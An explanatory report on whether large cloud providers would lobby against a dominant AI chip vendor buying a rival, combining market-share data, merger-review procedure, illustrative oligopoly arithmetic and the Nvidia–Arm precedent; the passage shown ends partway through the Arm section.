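# Would cloud providers lobby against a dominant AI chip vendor buying a rival, and who benefits from chip competition?

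## AI chips, cloud companies and how mergers are reviewed

An AI chip is a processor used mainly to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American chip designer, sells most of them. Its largest buyers include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are cloud providers, or companies that rent out computing power. They are also called hyperscalers because of their size. All three also design their own AI chips. If Nvidia tried to buy a rival, competition authorities in several countries would examine the deal and ask these buyers for their views. Whether the buyers would object, and whether their objection would also serve the people who ultimately pay for AI, depends on what each company buys, makes and owns, and on how merger reviews work.

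### Who sells AI chips

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output improves. Running it, called inference, means using those numbers to process a user's request. Both require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and an AI chip does many of these calculations at the same time. The hardware is expensive. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI.

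Nvidia designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that also makes nearly all of the chips Nvidia's rivals sell. Production has not kept up with demand, so a buyer who dislikes Nvidia's price often cannot order more chips from a rival instead. Nvidia has also reserved a great deal of future supply. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to the summary of its November filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

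Published estimates of Nvidia's share range from about 60% to about 90%, and much of the difference comes from which chips are counted. In a letter to Nvidia, Senator Warren's office (2026) put the company's share of high-end data center GPUs at roughly 90%. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the type of chip that Nvidia and its nearest direct rival, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), sell on the open market, so this is a share of open-market sales and excludes the chips Google designs for its own data centers. A Chinese survey of Nvidia's competitors, 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), also gives about 90%, but for "AI accelerators". *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cites industry estimates of around 80% for high-end data center chips. It is less clear which chips those two totals include.

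Nvidia's share looks different when in-house AI chips are included and each chip is weighted by its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had a little over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but only about half of the chips by number. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths for November 2026. The two computing-power figures may not be counted the same way, so they are not good evidence of a decline. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cover only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei), so they leave out Microsoft's in-house chip, Maia. Most of their uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two.

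There is separate evidence that Google, at least, is becoming more important in AI chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts their combined computing power at that of 2 million H100s, the chip Nvidia released in 2022. That computing power was double the previous quarter's. Google and Amazon have also begun selling their chips to outsiders, as 虎嗅网 notes, which blurs the distinction between merchant and in-house chips that the share figures depend on.

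AMD's data center business is much smaller than Nvidia's. Its revenue was $6.7 billion in the quarter before August 2026, and growing by more than 100% a year, while Nvidia's was $89 billion in the quarter to late July. The comparison is rough, since AMD's figure includes ordinary server processors and Nvidia's includes networking equipment. Intel has had little success with AI chips so far, and Huawei sells mainly in China. About 150 companies, many of them startups, are working on AI chips of some kind. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported in November that AMD and other smaller rivals were starting to win over customers. Switching is slow largely because of software. Nvidia's programming toolkit, CUDA, runs only on Nvidia's chips, so a firm that has built its products on CUDA must rework its code before it can move, even if the new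 chip is cheaper or faster, as Koh explains.

### How much Nvidia depends on its largest customers

In the three months to October 25, 2026, Nvidia earned $115.8 billion in revenue, including $107.6 billion from data centers, with a gross margin of about 75%. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of revenue according to secwatch.observer's summary, which is 52% of the total. This share covers more than Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because "hyperscaler" usually includes Meta, which has no cloud division, and sometimes Oracle.

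The other $47.5 billion of data center revenue came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, and had grown by 195% in a year. These figures imply that Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers grew by about 70%, and that hyperscalers accounted for about 62% of its revenue a year earlier. Nvidia still depends on a few very large customers, but less than it did then.

Nvidia also has to disclose any customer that brings in a tenth or more of its revenue, but not the customer's name. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* reports three such direct customers for the half-year to July 2026, at 16%, 15% and 13%. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that two of them made up 39% of one quarter's sales. These percentages can't safely be attributed to Microsoft or Amazon, because Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, and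 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that this can be a firm that assembles servers for someone else. The hyperscale total is the better guide to who ultimately pays for the chips.

### Four roles of a cloud provider

As a customer of Nvidia, a large cloud provider wants low prices, early delivery and an alternative supplier. Having an alternative increases its buyer power, which is a customer's ability to get better terms because it is large or can credibly go elsewhere.

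The same cloud company may also design a competing chip, as Google does with the TPU, Amazon with Trainium and Microsoft with Maia. It then has some reason to be content with high Nvidia prices, because they make its own chip more attractive to customers who rent it and to managers deciding whether to keep funding its development.

A cloud provider is also a reseller, since it rents out time on the Nvidia chips it has bought. In that role, how its terms compare with those of other clouds matters more than the price itself. If Nvidia charged every cloud provider 10% more, each could hand on part of the increase to its customers (economists call that part the pass-through) and lose little business to the others. But a provider that alone paid 10% more, or got its chips three months late, would lose business to the rest.

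Cloud companies also invest in AI developers and chip firms. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and both developers rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Microsoft's venture fund has backed the chip startup d-Matrix, and in 2015 Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, which designs its chips. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer and also rents computing power to it benefits as an investor when that computing gets cheaper, but as a supplier when the price stays high.

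The three big clouds combine these roles in different proportions. Google is the least dependent on Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its own TPUs. It uses this computing power for its research lab, Google DeepMind, for search and advertising, and for outside customers, including Anthropic and Meta. Microsoft came second. An article reposted by longform.social gives it just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents on Epoch's estimates, mostly Nvidia chips with a few from AMD. TPU shipments in a single quarter of 2026 amounted to more than half of everything Microsoft had owned nine months earlier. Microsoft also rents capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out again. Amazon has about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and its mix of roles falls between Google's and Microsoft's. It buys many Nvidia chips, has an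 in-house chip in wide use, and counts Anthropic as a very large cloud customer.

CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer and smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. It rents out Nvidia's chips and has none of its own. It supplies OpenAI and Meta, and it was among the first to receive Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Its business depends largely on getting new chips early. Nvidia also owns some of its shares, and according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, authorities have in the past looked into whether Nvidia favors companies it has a stake in when deciding who gets chips first. CoreWeave would therefore have little to gain from quarreling publicly with Nvidia.

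Nobody outside these companies knows how important each role is. Epoch AI could not rank hyperscalers' three main uses for their chips: renting them out, supplying an in-house lab and running their own products.

### How a merger review works

If Nvidia bought AMD, it would be a horizontal merger, one between sellers of competing products. The usual worry is higher prices, because customers could no longer play the two sellers off against each other. A vertical merger joins a company with a supplier or customer. The usual worry there is foreclosure, meaning that the merged company may harm its rivals by denying them an input or access to customers, or by giving them worse terms. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, raises worries about foreclosure. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes US and European officials asking whether the deal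 would lock developers into Nvidia's hardware.

A customer has an obvious reason to oppose a horizontal merger that would raise the price it pays, but a rival outside the merger may well profit from it, because it can raise its own price too. A company like Google is both customer and rival, so an official would learn little from whether it objected without knowing its reasons.

In the United States, the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 requires the companies in most deals above a certain value ($133.9 million in 2026) to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the antitrust division of the Department of Justice, and then to wait before completing the deal. The agencies agree which of them will review it. During the initial waiting period, normally 30 days, the staff read the filing, look at what the companies sell and call some of their customers and competitors. Most reviews end at this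 stage, and the companies may complete the purchase if the agency takes no action by the end of the period. If the staff want a little more time, the buyer can withdraw its filing and submit it again, which restarts the waiting period.

If the agency still has doubts, it issues a second request, a long demand for internal documents, sales data and sworn answers. The companies may not close the deal until both have substantially complied and, usually, another 30 days have passed. Compliance can take months, and the companies often agree to give the agency extra time, so a contested review commonly lasts about a year.

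After its review, the agency may drop the matter or settle, usually on condition that the buyer sell part of the business or accept limits on its conduct. Otherwise it has to sue. Neither agency can block a merger on its own at this stage, so it must persuade a federal judge to stop the deal. The FTC typically asks the judge for a temporary halt while its own in-house trial goes ahead. Many companies abandon the deal when the agency sues, or earlier, because their financing and contracts would expire before the trial ended.

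The agencies can investigate a deal that required no filing, and they can sue after a deal has closed, because the law against harmful mergers is separate from the duty to file. Senator Warren's office relied on this when it wrote to Nvidia about its license-and-hire deal with the chip startup Groq. In such a deal, a company licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company.

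In the European Union, the European Commission can prohibit a merger, and the companies must go to court to overturn the decision. The first phase of a review takes 25 working days and an in-depth phase takes 90, and both can be extended. According to Bologa, the Commission normally has jurisdiction only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. A purchase of Hugging Face, which has revenue of about $150 million a year, would ordinarily fall below that threshold, although national authorities can sometimes refer a smaller deal to the Commission. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can also block a deal without going to a judge first. Companies don't have to notify it of a merger, but it can open a case on its own initiative and stop the two businesses from integrating while it investigates. A buyer as large as Nvidia would have to satisfy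 all of these authorities, and probably China's, so an objector who fails to persuade US regulators can try again elsewhere.

### How outsiders make themselves heard

A company such as Microsoft most commonly influences a merger review by answering questions when the agency's staff call. The staff ask customers whom they buy from, what they would do if the price rose, and whether they have ever used one seller's offer to negotiate a lower price from another. A big buyer can answer these questions better than anyone. Later in the review, the agency can compel answers and documents with a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. A company that hands over damaging evidence under such a demand has not necessarily taken a position on the merger.

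Outsiders can also approach the agency without being asked. Large companies have lawyers and economists write papers for it, with price data and a theory of how the merger would cause harm. Others publish their case. Bologa reports that ten civil society organizations wrote to European competition authorities to urge an investigation of the Hugging Face purchase. If the agency sues, it will want customers to testify, which is a greater burden because the merging companies' lawyers can cross-examine the witness and demand the customer's internal emails.

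Politicians don't vote on mergers, but they can pressure the agencies, hold hearings and embarrass the buyer. In March 2026, for example, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal sent Nvidia a list of questions about Groq and gave it about two weeks to answer. A cloud provider could ask for such a letter in a private meeting, and the letter wouldn't have to mention the request.

Outsiders can see hardly any of this. The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act forbids the agencies to publish what the merging companies file, except in a legal proceeding, and similar rules protect what third parties are compelled to hand over. The agencies seldom confirm that an investigation exists. News of the Justice Department's inquiry into the Hugging Face deal, for instance, came from a Reuters report that relied on unnamed sources. Companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying and on which subjects,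 but not which side they took. The law also exempts communications with an agency about its own law enforcement investigation, so a cloud provider that helped the Justice Department build a case against Nvidia would not have to include that work in its lobbying reports.

The secrecy is reasonable because the evidence includes prices, product plans and contract terms that would be useful to competitors, and a customer who already waits months for chips may fear that complaining will make it wait longer. But it also makes it hard to find out later who opposed a deal. A company's public silence reveals little, since the company may have been content with the merger, indifferent to it, or opposed to it in a submission of several hundred pages to the agency.

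## If Nvidia tried to buy AMD: what each cloud company would gain or lose

If Nvidia bought AMD, one company would own the two main sellers of GPUs on the open market, and cloud companies would expect to pay more for chips. But a cloud company's profit depends on its competitors' costs as well as its own. If its competitors' costs rise more than its own, its profit can rise even as its customers pay higher prices. The easiest way to work through this is with small, invented numbers.

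### Two clouds, three cases

Two cloud companies, A and B, rent out identical computing power. Each decides how much to offer, and the price settles where customers will rent the total. Economists call this Cournot competition, and it suits an industry where companies must build data centers before renting them out. If the two offer Q units in total, the price is P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs a cloud company 40, with 30 for chips and 10 for everything else.

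A's profit is its margin on each unit times the number of units, or (100 − qA − qB − cA) × qA, where qA and qB are the two quantities and cA is A's cost per unit. A adds capacity until one more unit would no longer raise its profit. Taking B's quantity as given, that happens when 100 − 2qA − qB − cA = 0. The condition for B is the same with the letters swapped, and solving the two together gives

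qA = (100 − 2cA + cB) / 3

P = (100 + cA + cB) / 3

A's margin, P − cA, equals qA, so A's profit is qA squared. The customers' benefit is their consumer surplus, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay. With a straight demand line, this surplus is a triangle with an area of Q²/2.

At a cost of 40 per unit, each cloud rents out 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400. Consumer surplus is 800. The merger then raises the price of chips by 20%, from 30 to 36. The effect depends on how many chips A designs for itself, assuming its in-house chips still cost 30.

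| | Price | A's profit | B's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 60 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Case 1: both clouds buy all their chips | 64 | 324 | 324 | 648 |
| Case 2: A makes half its chips | 63 | 400 | 289 | 684.5 |
| Case 3: A makes all its chips | 62 | 484 | 256 | 722 |

In Case 1, both clouds' costs rise by 6 per unit and the price rises by 4. Each cloud earns 2 less per unit and rents out two fewer units, so its profit falls by 76.

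In Case 2, A's cost rises by only 3, because half its chips cost what they did before. The price also rises by 3, so A keeps the same margin and the same number of customers, and has no financial reason to care about the merger. B's cost rises by twice as much as the price, and B loses 111.

In Case 3, A's cost does not change. B cuts its output to 16 units, which raises the price to 62, and A expands to 22 units and earns 2 more on each. A gains 84 from the merger because its customers pay the higher price, so goodwill between A and its customers would not align their interests.

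In all three cases, a cloud gains if the market price rises by more than its own cost. With two clouds, A breaks even when it buys exactly half its chips. The threshold is easier to meet when A has more competitors. If two competitors buy all their chips, A gains as long as it buys less than two-thirds of its own, and with three such competitors, less than three-quarters. A cloud could therefore be one of the merged company's biggest customers and still profit from the merger, provided its competitors depended on the merged company even more.

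Kimmel (1992), in *Effects of Cost Changes on Oligopolists' Profits*, found that a cost increase for every firm in a Cournot market can raise profits for some or even all of them. Which firms gain depends on their market shares, the number of firms and the shape of demand. They all gain only if demand is so strongly curved that the customers who remain after a price rise are much less sensitive to the next one. The result that both clouds lose in Case 1 therefore depends partly on the assumption that the demand line is straight.

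### How the burden divides

In Case 1 the users lose 152, and so do the two clouds combined. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) gives a formula that explains why the losses are equal. The users' loss divided by the sellers' loss is ρ / (1 − (1 − θ)ρ), where ρ is pass-through and θ is an index of market power that runs from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly. Two equal Cournot sellers have a θ of one-half, and here they pass on 4 of the cost increase of 6, so ρ is two-thirds and the ratio is exactly 1. For a monopolist with straight-line demand, the ratio is one-half. As the clouds compete harder, the ratio rises without limit, because the users end up paying nearly all of the cost increase.

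So if the cloud companies were alike, their complaints would indicate fairly well whether users were being harmed, but not how much. In Case 3, their reactions don't reliably indicate even whether users are being harmed, because one company objects and the other is pleased.

The table also applies the same 20% price increase to each case, which overstates the danger in Case 3. Suppose a chip that sells for 30 costs 7.5 to produce, a gross margin of 75%, about the same as Nvidia's. In Case 1, the merged company's sales fall from 40 chips to 36, and its gross profit rises from 900 to 1,026. In Case 3, where only B buys, sales fall from 20 to 16 and gross profit rises only from 450 to 456. The merged company would earn slightly more there with an increase of about 12%. A's in-house chips therefore give B and the users some protection, even if A never sells any.

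How much protection in-house chips give A depends on whether it can get more of them. Case 2 assumes that A can always cover half its needs with them. Suppose instead that A can get only 10 and has to buy the rest. Its next chip then costs 36, whatever it paid for the first ten, and A sets its capacity based on that 36. The price goes to 64 and users lose the full 152, as if A had no chips of its own, while A earns 384 and loses only 16. This version may be closer to the current situation. An industry analyst quoted in Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that Google has to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips because it can't get enough TPUs to fill its data centers.

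### Fierce competition and full data centers

The two-thirds figure depends on the example's assumptions. With straight-line demand and constant costs, n equal Cournot sellers pass on n/(n + 1) of a cost increase. *Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz, 2019) shows this share rising from 50% for a monopolist toward 100% as the number of firms grows.

Competition can also be fierce with only two clouds. If A and B undercut each other until the price equals their cost, they charge 40 before the merger and 46 after it, so pass-through is 100%. Consumer surplus falls from 1,800 to 1,458, but neither cloud loses anything because neither was making a profit. They would have no reason to spend money opposing the merger. If A made all its own chips, it could charge just under 46, take every customer and earn about 324 instead of nothing. A would then favor the merger, B would still have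 no profit to lose, and users would lose as much as before.

That example only works if both clouds buy from the merged company, or if one doesn't depend on it at all. More often, a cost increase affects only some sellers. Oxera's *If you don’t know, you can pass* notes that an affected firm may then pass on only part of the increase, or none, to stay competitive with the others. If B alone had to pay 6 more in the original Cournot example, the price would rise by 2.

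The belief that competition raises pass-through also depends on the cost of each extra unit staying flat as output grows. Ritz shows that if each extra unit costs noticeably more than the last, a more competitive market can pass on less. Cloud companies may well face rising costs of this kind, because the next data center often needs a worse site or a more expensive power supply.

In the extreme case, capacity is fixed and pass-through is zero. Suppose a shortage limits each cloud to 15 units. The price is 70, because that is what users will pay for 30 units, and it stays at 70 when chips become more expensive. Each cloud that buys its chips loses 90, and users lose nothing. A cloud with its own chips gains nothing, because the price it charges doesn't rise. During a shortage, cloud companies would therefore have good reason to fight the merger, but their customers would have little reason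 to, at least until supply caught up.

There is little evidence on which of these situations is typical. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review written for Britain's competition authority at the time, found few studies that link pass-through to market concentration. *Pass-through in a concentrated industry* (Miller, Osborne and Sheu, 2017) used 30 years of data on American cement and found that producers passed on more than 100% of changes in fuel costs. Cement is very different from cloud computing, but the result shows that sellers with market power don't always absorb part of a cost increase.

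The clouds' customers are often AI developers, who can pass on part of a price increase to their own customers. RBB Economics points out that the share reaching the final price is the product of the pass-through rates along the chain. If clouds pass on two-thirds of a 6-unit increase, developers pay 4 more, and if they pass on two-thirds of that, the final user pays about 2.7 more. The developers bear the remaining 1.3, so a company like OpenAI or Anthropic has its own reason to oppose the merger.

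### Individual bargains and lump sums

Large buyers negotiate prices, although the analysis so far has assumed that every cloud company pays the same for the same chip. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for servers with Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips.

Such a discount depends on what the buyer could do if the talks failed. If two cloud companies could each buy AMD chips for 25 and would need to spend another 5 per chip adapting their software, Nvidia could not charge either of them more than 30. If Nvidia owned AMD, that alternative would disappear. The next best might be an in-house chip, at an effective cost of 32 for one company and 36 for the other, which has a weaker design team. The first company's price would go up by 2 and the second's by 6.

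With those increases, the first cloud's profit rises from 400 to about 427, even though it buys every chip from the merged company and pays more for each. The second cloud's profit falls to about 278, and the price to users rises to about 62.7. A credible alternative can therefore turn a cloud from an opponent of the merger into a beneficiary, even if the cloud never uses it. The merged company could also deal with opposition inexpensively by offering its most influential customer a better price than the others get.

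A merger could also hurt the large buyers. Epoch AI describes Nvidia as supporting neoclouds, partly by investing in them, to keep a few powerful customers from dominating the market. If hyperscalers could no longer turn to AMD, they might lose the discounts they have now. If neoclouds never had such discounts, hyperscalers' costs would rise more than neoclouds' costs. Hyperscalers would then object to losing their cost advantage over smaller competitors, which is a different complaint from the one their own customers would have.

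Instead of raising the price per chip, the merged company could charge each cloud a lump sum, perhaps as a fee for early access to new products. A charge of 76 would leave each cloud with a profit of 324, as in Case 1, but would not raise the cost of supplying an extra unit of computing. Each cloud would therefore still offer 20 units at a price of 60, and users would lose nothing in the short run. If a chip costs 7.5 to produce, the seller would also earn more, because the lump sum brings in an extra 76 from each cloud, compared with 63 from the 20% price increase in Case 1.

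A cloud company would lobby just as hard against the fee as against the price increase, so an official could not tell from the company's loss whether its users would end up paying more. Over a longer period they might, even with the fee, because clouds with lower profits may build fewer data centers and a small one may leave the market. RBB Economics likewise warns against assuming that firms never pass on fixed costs.

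### Slower progress

Buyers of AI chips care at least as much about how fast the chips improve as about this year's price. Suppose the chips needed for one unit of computing cost 30 today, and would cost 18 in two years if Nvidia and AMD kept competing but 24 if they merged. With two clouds that buy all their chips, the price to users would fall from 60 to 56 after a merger, instead of to 52. The merger would leave users 184 worse off and each cloud 92 worse off than continued competition, even though chip prices and user prices would both still fall.

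This loss is larger than the one in Case 1 but much harder to prove, because proving it means forecasting products that do not exist. Nvidia would presumably argue that a combined engineering staff would improve chips faster. A cloud company with its own chip project is in a good position to judge that argument, but it is also an interested party, because its own chip has less catching up to do if Nvidia's chips improve more slowly.

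### Rivals outside the merger

The gains to A so far come from its cloud business. A company that sells chips to others has a more direct reason to welcome the merger. When some firms merge and restrict their output to raise the price, a firm that stayed out can sell at the higher price without restricting its own output. Each firm would therefore like the others to merge without it. George Stigler described this obstacle to gaining a monopoly by merger in *Monopoly and Oligopoly by Merger* (1950). Mackay's *Mergers for Monopoly* notes that new entrants and antitrust law are commonly seen as the main obstacles.

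Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, showed that firms in a Cournot market can lose profit by merging. Suppose three identical sellers, each with a cost of 40, face the same demand as in the earlier two-firm example. The price is 55 and each earns 225. If two of them merge and save no costs, the market returns to the two-firm case, where the price is 60 and each firm earns 400. The merging firms' combined profit falls from 450 to 400, while the outsider's rises from 225 to 400.

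Deneckere and Davidson, in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition* (1985), modeled firms that sell differing products and compete by setting prices. Mergers in this model are profitable for the firms that merge, but the outsiders still gain more. AI chips fit neither model exactly. Nvidia's and AMD's chips differ and both companies set prices, as in Deneckere and Davidson, but limited manufacturing capacity also makes quantities matter. In both models, though, a seller outside the merger benefits if the merger raises prices, which is the result that matters for a cloud company.

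Amazon and Google are starting to sell their own AI chips to outsiders. Amazon will sell Trainium chips directly to customers from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Epoch AI reports that Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026. In the example, a cloud company that buys all its chips loses 76 in Case 1. If it also sold 13 of its own chips to outsiders and could raise their price by 6 along with everyone else, it would earn 78 more and come out 2 ahead.

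This has a limit, because selling chips to a competing cloud lowers that competitor's costs and erodes the seller's own advantage in renting out computing power. A merged Nvidia would also be a stronger rival in ways unrelated to price. It could order from TSMC for both product lines and might crowd out smaller chip designers. A cloud that sells chips might oppose the merger for that reason, and it could present this concern to regulators as worry about its customers.

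### From a loss to a decision to lobby

A company that would lose from a merger does not automatically oppose it. It has to believe that opposing it is worth the trouble. The expected benefit is

(change in the chance of blocking the deal × loss avoided) − direct cost − (chance of retaliation × its cost)

B loses 144 in Case 3, more than a third of its profit. If its lobbying raises the chance that the authorities block the merger by 10 percentage points, the expected gain from lobbying is 14.4. Suppose lawyers and economists cost 2, and B sees a 20% chance that Nvidia would retaliate with late deliveries that cost it 50. The expected cost of retaliation is then 10, which leaves a net gain of 2.4, so B objects. If the chance of retaliation were 25%, the total expected cost would be 14.5 and B would not object.

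For the largest companies, lawyers' fees hardly matter. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. If it still accounts for a fifth, a 20% price increase would add about $4 billion to its quarterly bill at Nvidia's latest sales figures, assuming it didn't cut its purchases or pass on any of the increase. That is far more than a merger submission would cost. The decision to object therefore depends on whether the company could change the outcome and what Nvidia might do to it afterward.

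A customer's objection might not change much, because American merger law starts from a presumption against combining two leading competitors, and the agency could well sue without any encouragement. If the agency would probably win anyway, B's evidence might add only 5 points, worth 7.2, less than the cost of 12 in the first version of the example. An objection is worth most when the case could go either way.

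The case for speaking up is stronger over several years, because the loss of 144 would recur every year and a merger is hard to undo. Over five years B would lose 720, and 10 points of that is 72, while retaliation may last for only one chip generation. The risk also depends on how the case ends. If the authorities block the merger, B can still turn to AMD when Nvidia's deliveries are late, but if they allow it, B will have complained about its only large supplier. It would take evidence from real cases to show how often dominant sellers punish customers, but a customer may stay silent for fear of retaliation even if no one has threatened it.

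In Case 3, A gains 84 from the merger, so by the same calculation it would pay up to 8.4 to lower the chance of a block by 10 percentage points. But A would probably do nothing, because publicly supporting a merger that raises customers' prices would be awkward.

### Waiting for someone else to object

If the authorities block the merger, every cloud company that would have lost from it benefits, including those that said nothing. In Case 1 each cloud loses 76 from the merger, so raising the chance of a block by 10 percentage points is worth 7.6 to each. If objecting costs 9, including the risk of retaliation, neither cloud will object alone, even though the objection would be worth 15.2 to the two together.

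If objecting costs 5, a cloud company that objects alone would gain a net 2.6. It would still prefer that the other company object, because it would then get the full 7.6 without paying anything, so both may wait. Fear of retaliation makes this free riding worse, since only a company that objects runs that risk. Once one company has objected, a second objection probably adds less, perhaps 3 points, worth about 2.3, so the other has even less reason to join in. The number of companies that object is therefore a poor measure of how many would lose from the deal.

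The AI chip market is better placed than most to overcome the free-rider problem, because a few companies have so much at stake. Epoch AI calculates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a company the size of Microsoft might object even if no one else did. Meta, which does not rent out computing power, may also object. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip, the MI300X, in 2024, though Epoch AI treats that figure as high-end. Meta would lose its second supplier without gaining from higher cloud prices, and cloud companies could leave the objections to Meta.

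Cloud companies can also share the cost through a trade association, which also hides who asked for the objection. The reviewing agency's confidential calls to customers help too, because answering takes little effort, and a company must comply with a formal demand for documents. Users have no such help. In Case 3 they lose 78 in total, almost as much as A gains, but if there were a thousand of them, each would lose less than a tenth of a unit and would have little reason to write even a letter.

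### What each company would be likely to do

Of the three big clouds, Microsoft should be the most opposed. It buys the most from Nvidia, and by Omdia's estimate it took about 30% of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024. It has far fewer chips of its own design than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft would lose a supplier it uses, and its evidence against the deal should be about price, such as times when an offer from AMD got it a better deal from Nvidia. The model also implies that Nvidia would try to win over Microsoft first, with a long contract at a guaranteed price. If Microsoft signed such a contract and kept objecting just as strongly, it would have to be objecting for some reason other than its chip bill.

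Amazon would probably be less committed to opposing the deal. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that most of the AI computing power Amazon has acquired so far runs on Nvidia chips, so for now it would lose from the deal. But it never relied much on AMD. It considered offering AMD's AI chips on its cloud and dropped the idea when customers showed little interest. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon's custom chip business has passed an annual revenue run rate of $25 billion and is growing by more than 100% a year. Amazon would therefore probably object mildly in 2026 and less in 2028, after it has started selling Trainium to outsiders. Any strong objection would probably concern access to manufacturing or software. If Amazon fought the price increase harder as its own chip sales grew, that would contradict the model.

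Google has the least reason to object on price. TPUs provide about three quarters of its computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, so of the three companies it most resembles cloud A in Case 3. It still buys Nvidia chips when it runs short of TPUs, so its costs would rise a little, but other clouds' costs would rise more. The model predicts that Google would answer the agency's questions but volunteer little else. If Google led the opposition instead, the most likely reason would be something the arithmetic leaves out, such as a fear that the merged company would get priority over it at TSMC.

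A neocloud such as CoreWeave would probably say nothing in public against the merger, or even welcome it, although the merger would be against its interests. Like B, it would face the largest increase in cost and have no protection, but Nvidia is both its supplier and a shareholder. Neoclouds without Nvidia's money, especially any that rent out AMD chips, would probably be readier to complain. Comparing the two groups would help show whether CoreWeave was afraid of Nvidia or content with the merger, and so would CoreWeave's answers to a confidential legal demand. If those answers were hostile while its public statements were friendly, it was probably afraid. If both were friendly, Nvidia may have promised it a smaller price increase than its competitors would get, in which case CoreWeave could gain from the merger.

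## Nvidia and Arm, 2020–2022: cloud companies object to a deal

In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company that designs processors, from the Japanese investment group SoftBank for $40 billion. Google, Microsoft and Amazon reportedly objected, and authorities in America, Europe and Asia investigated. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022. Unlike a purchase of AMD, this would have been a vertical merger, because Arm did not sell AI chips but supplied the cloud companies' own chip designers.

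### What Arm licensed and who needed it

A server's central processing unit (CPU) runs its software and, in an AI data center, sends the heavy arithmetic to GPUs. Every CPU has an instruction set, a fixed list of commands that software can give it, and software prepared for one set needs reworking before it runs well on another. In 2020 nearly all servers used the x86 instruction set, which Intel and AMD kept for their own chips. Arm licensed a different one widely, for fees and royalties. More than 500 companies held licenses, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Federal Trade Commission Sues to Block Nvidia's Planned Arm Acquisition* (2021). Most bought finished CPU designs to put in their own chips. Others held an architectural license, which let them design their own CPUs to run Arm software.

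This mattered to Amazon because it builds its Graviton processor, introduced in 2018, around Arm's CPU designs. Amazon rents out Graviton servers alongside servers with Intel and AMD processors. Without Arm, it would have had to buy finished x86 chips or spend years developing a CPU and persuading software companies to support it.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked the industry about alternatives to Arm for *NVIDIA* (2021), its report to the British government on the deal. Almost all the data center CPU suppliers that responded rated the other licensable designs as weak at best. One supplier gave a medium rating to RISC-V, a free instruction set, but put it at least five years behind Arm. Intel had announced in March 2021 that it would start licensing x86, but only to customers of its own factories, and it would have competed with its licensees.

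SmartNICs depended even more on Arm. These are network cards with their own processors, which take over networking, storage and security work from the CPU. Nearly all of them used Arm designs, including Intel's and those Amazon built for itself.

Arm's customers also valued its neutrality. Because Arm sold no chips, they could tell it what they planned to build and get help with the design. The FTC (2021) noted that people in the industry called Arm their "Switzerland". But Nvidia already sold SmartNICs and was developing Grace, an Arm-based server CPU. After the merger, companies designing competing chips would have had to share their plans with an Nvidia subsidiary.

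### Who objected, and who didn't

Bloomberg reported in February 2021 that Google, Microsoft and the phone chip maker Qualcomm had complained to American regulators. The Telegraph reported Amazon's opposition that August. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and none of the three cloud companies is known to have published its objections. When the FTC sued in December, Vanian (2021) still wrote only that Microsoft, Google and Qualcomm had "reportedly complained" in *Federal Trade Commission sues Nvidia to block its $40 billion Arm acquisition*.

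The official record supports the newspaper reports but doesn't confirm them. The CMA says that most of the customers and competitors who answered its questions about data centers raised concerns, but it doesn't name them. It also cites a cloud company that valued Arm as a way to depend less on Intel, although a company could tell an official this without asking for the deal to be stopped.

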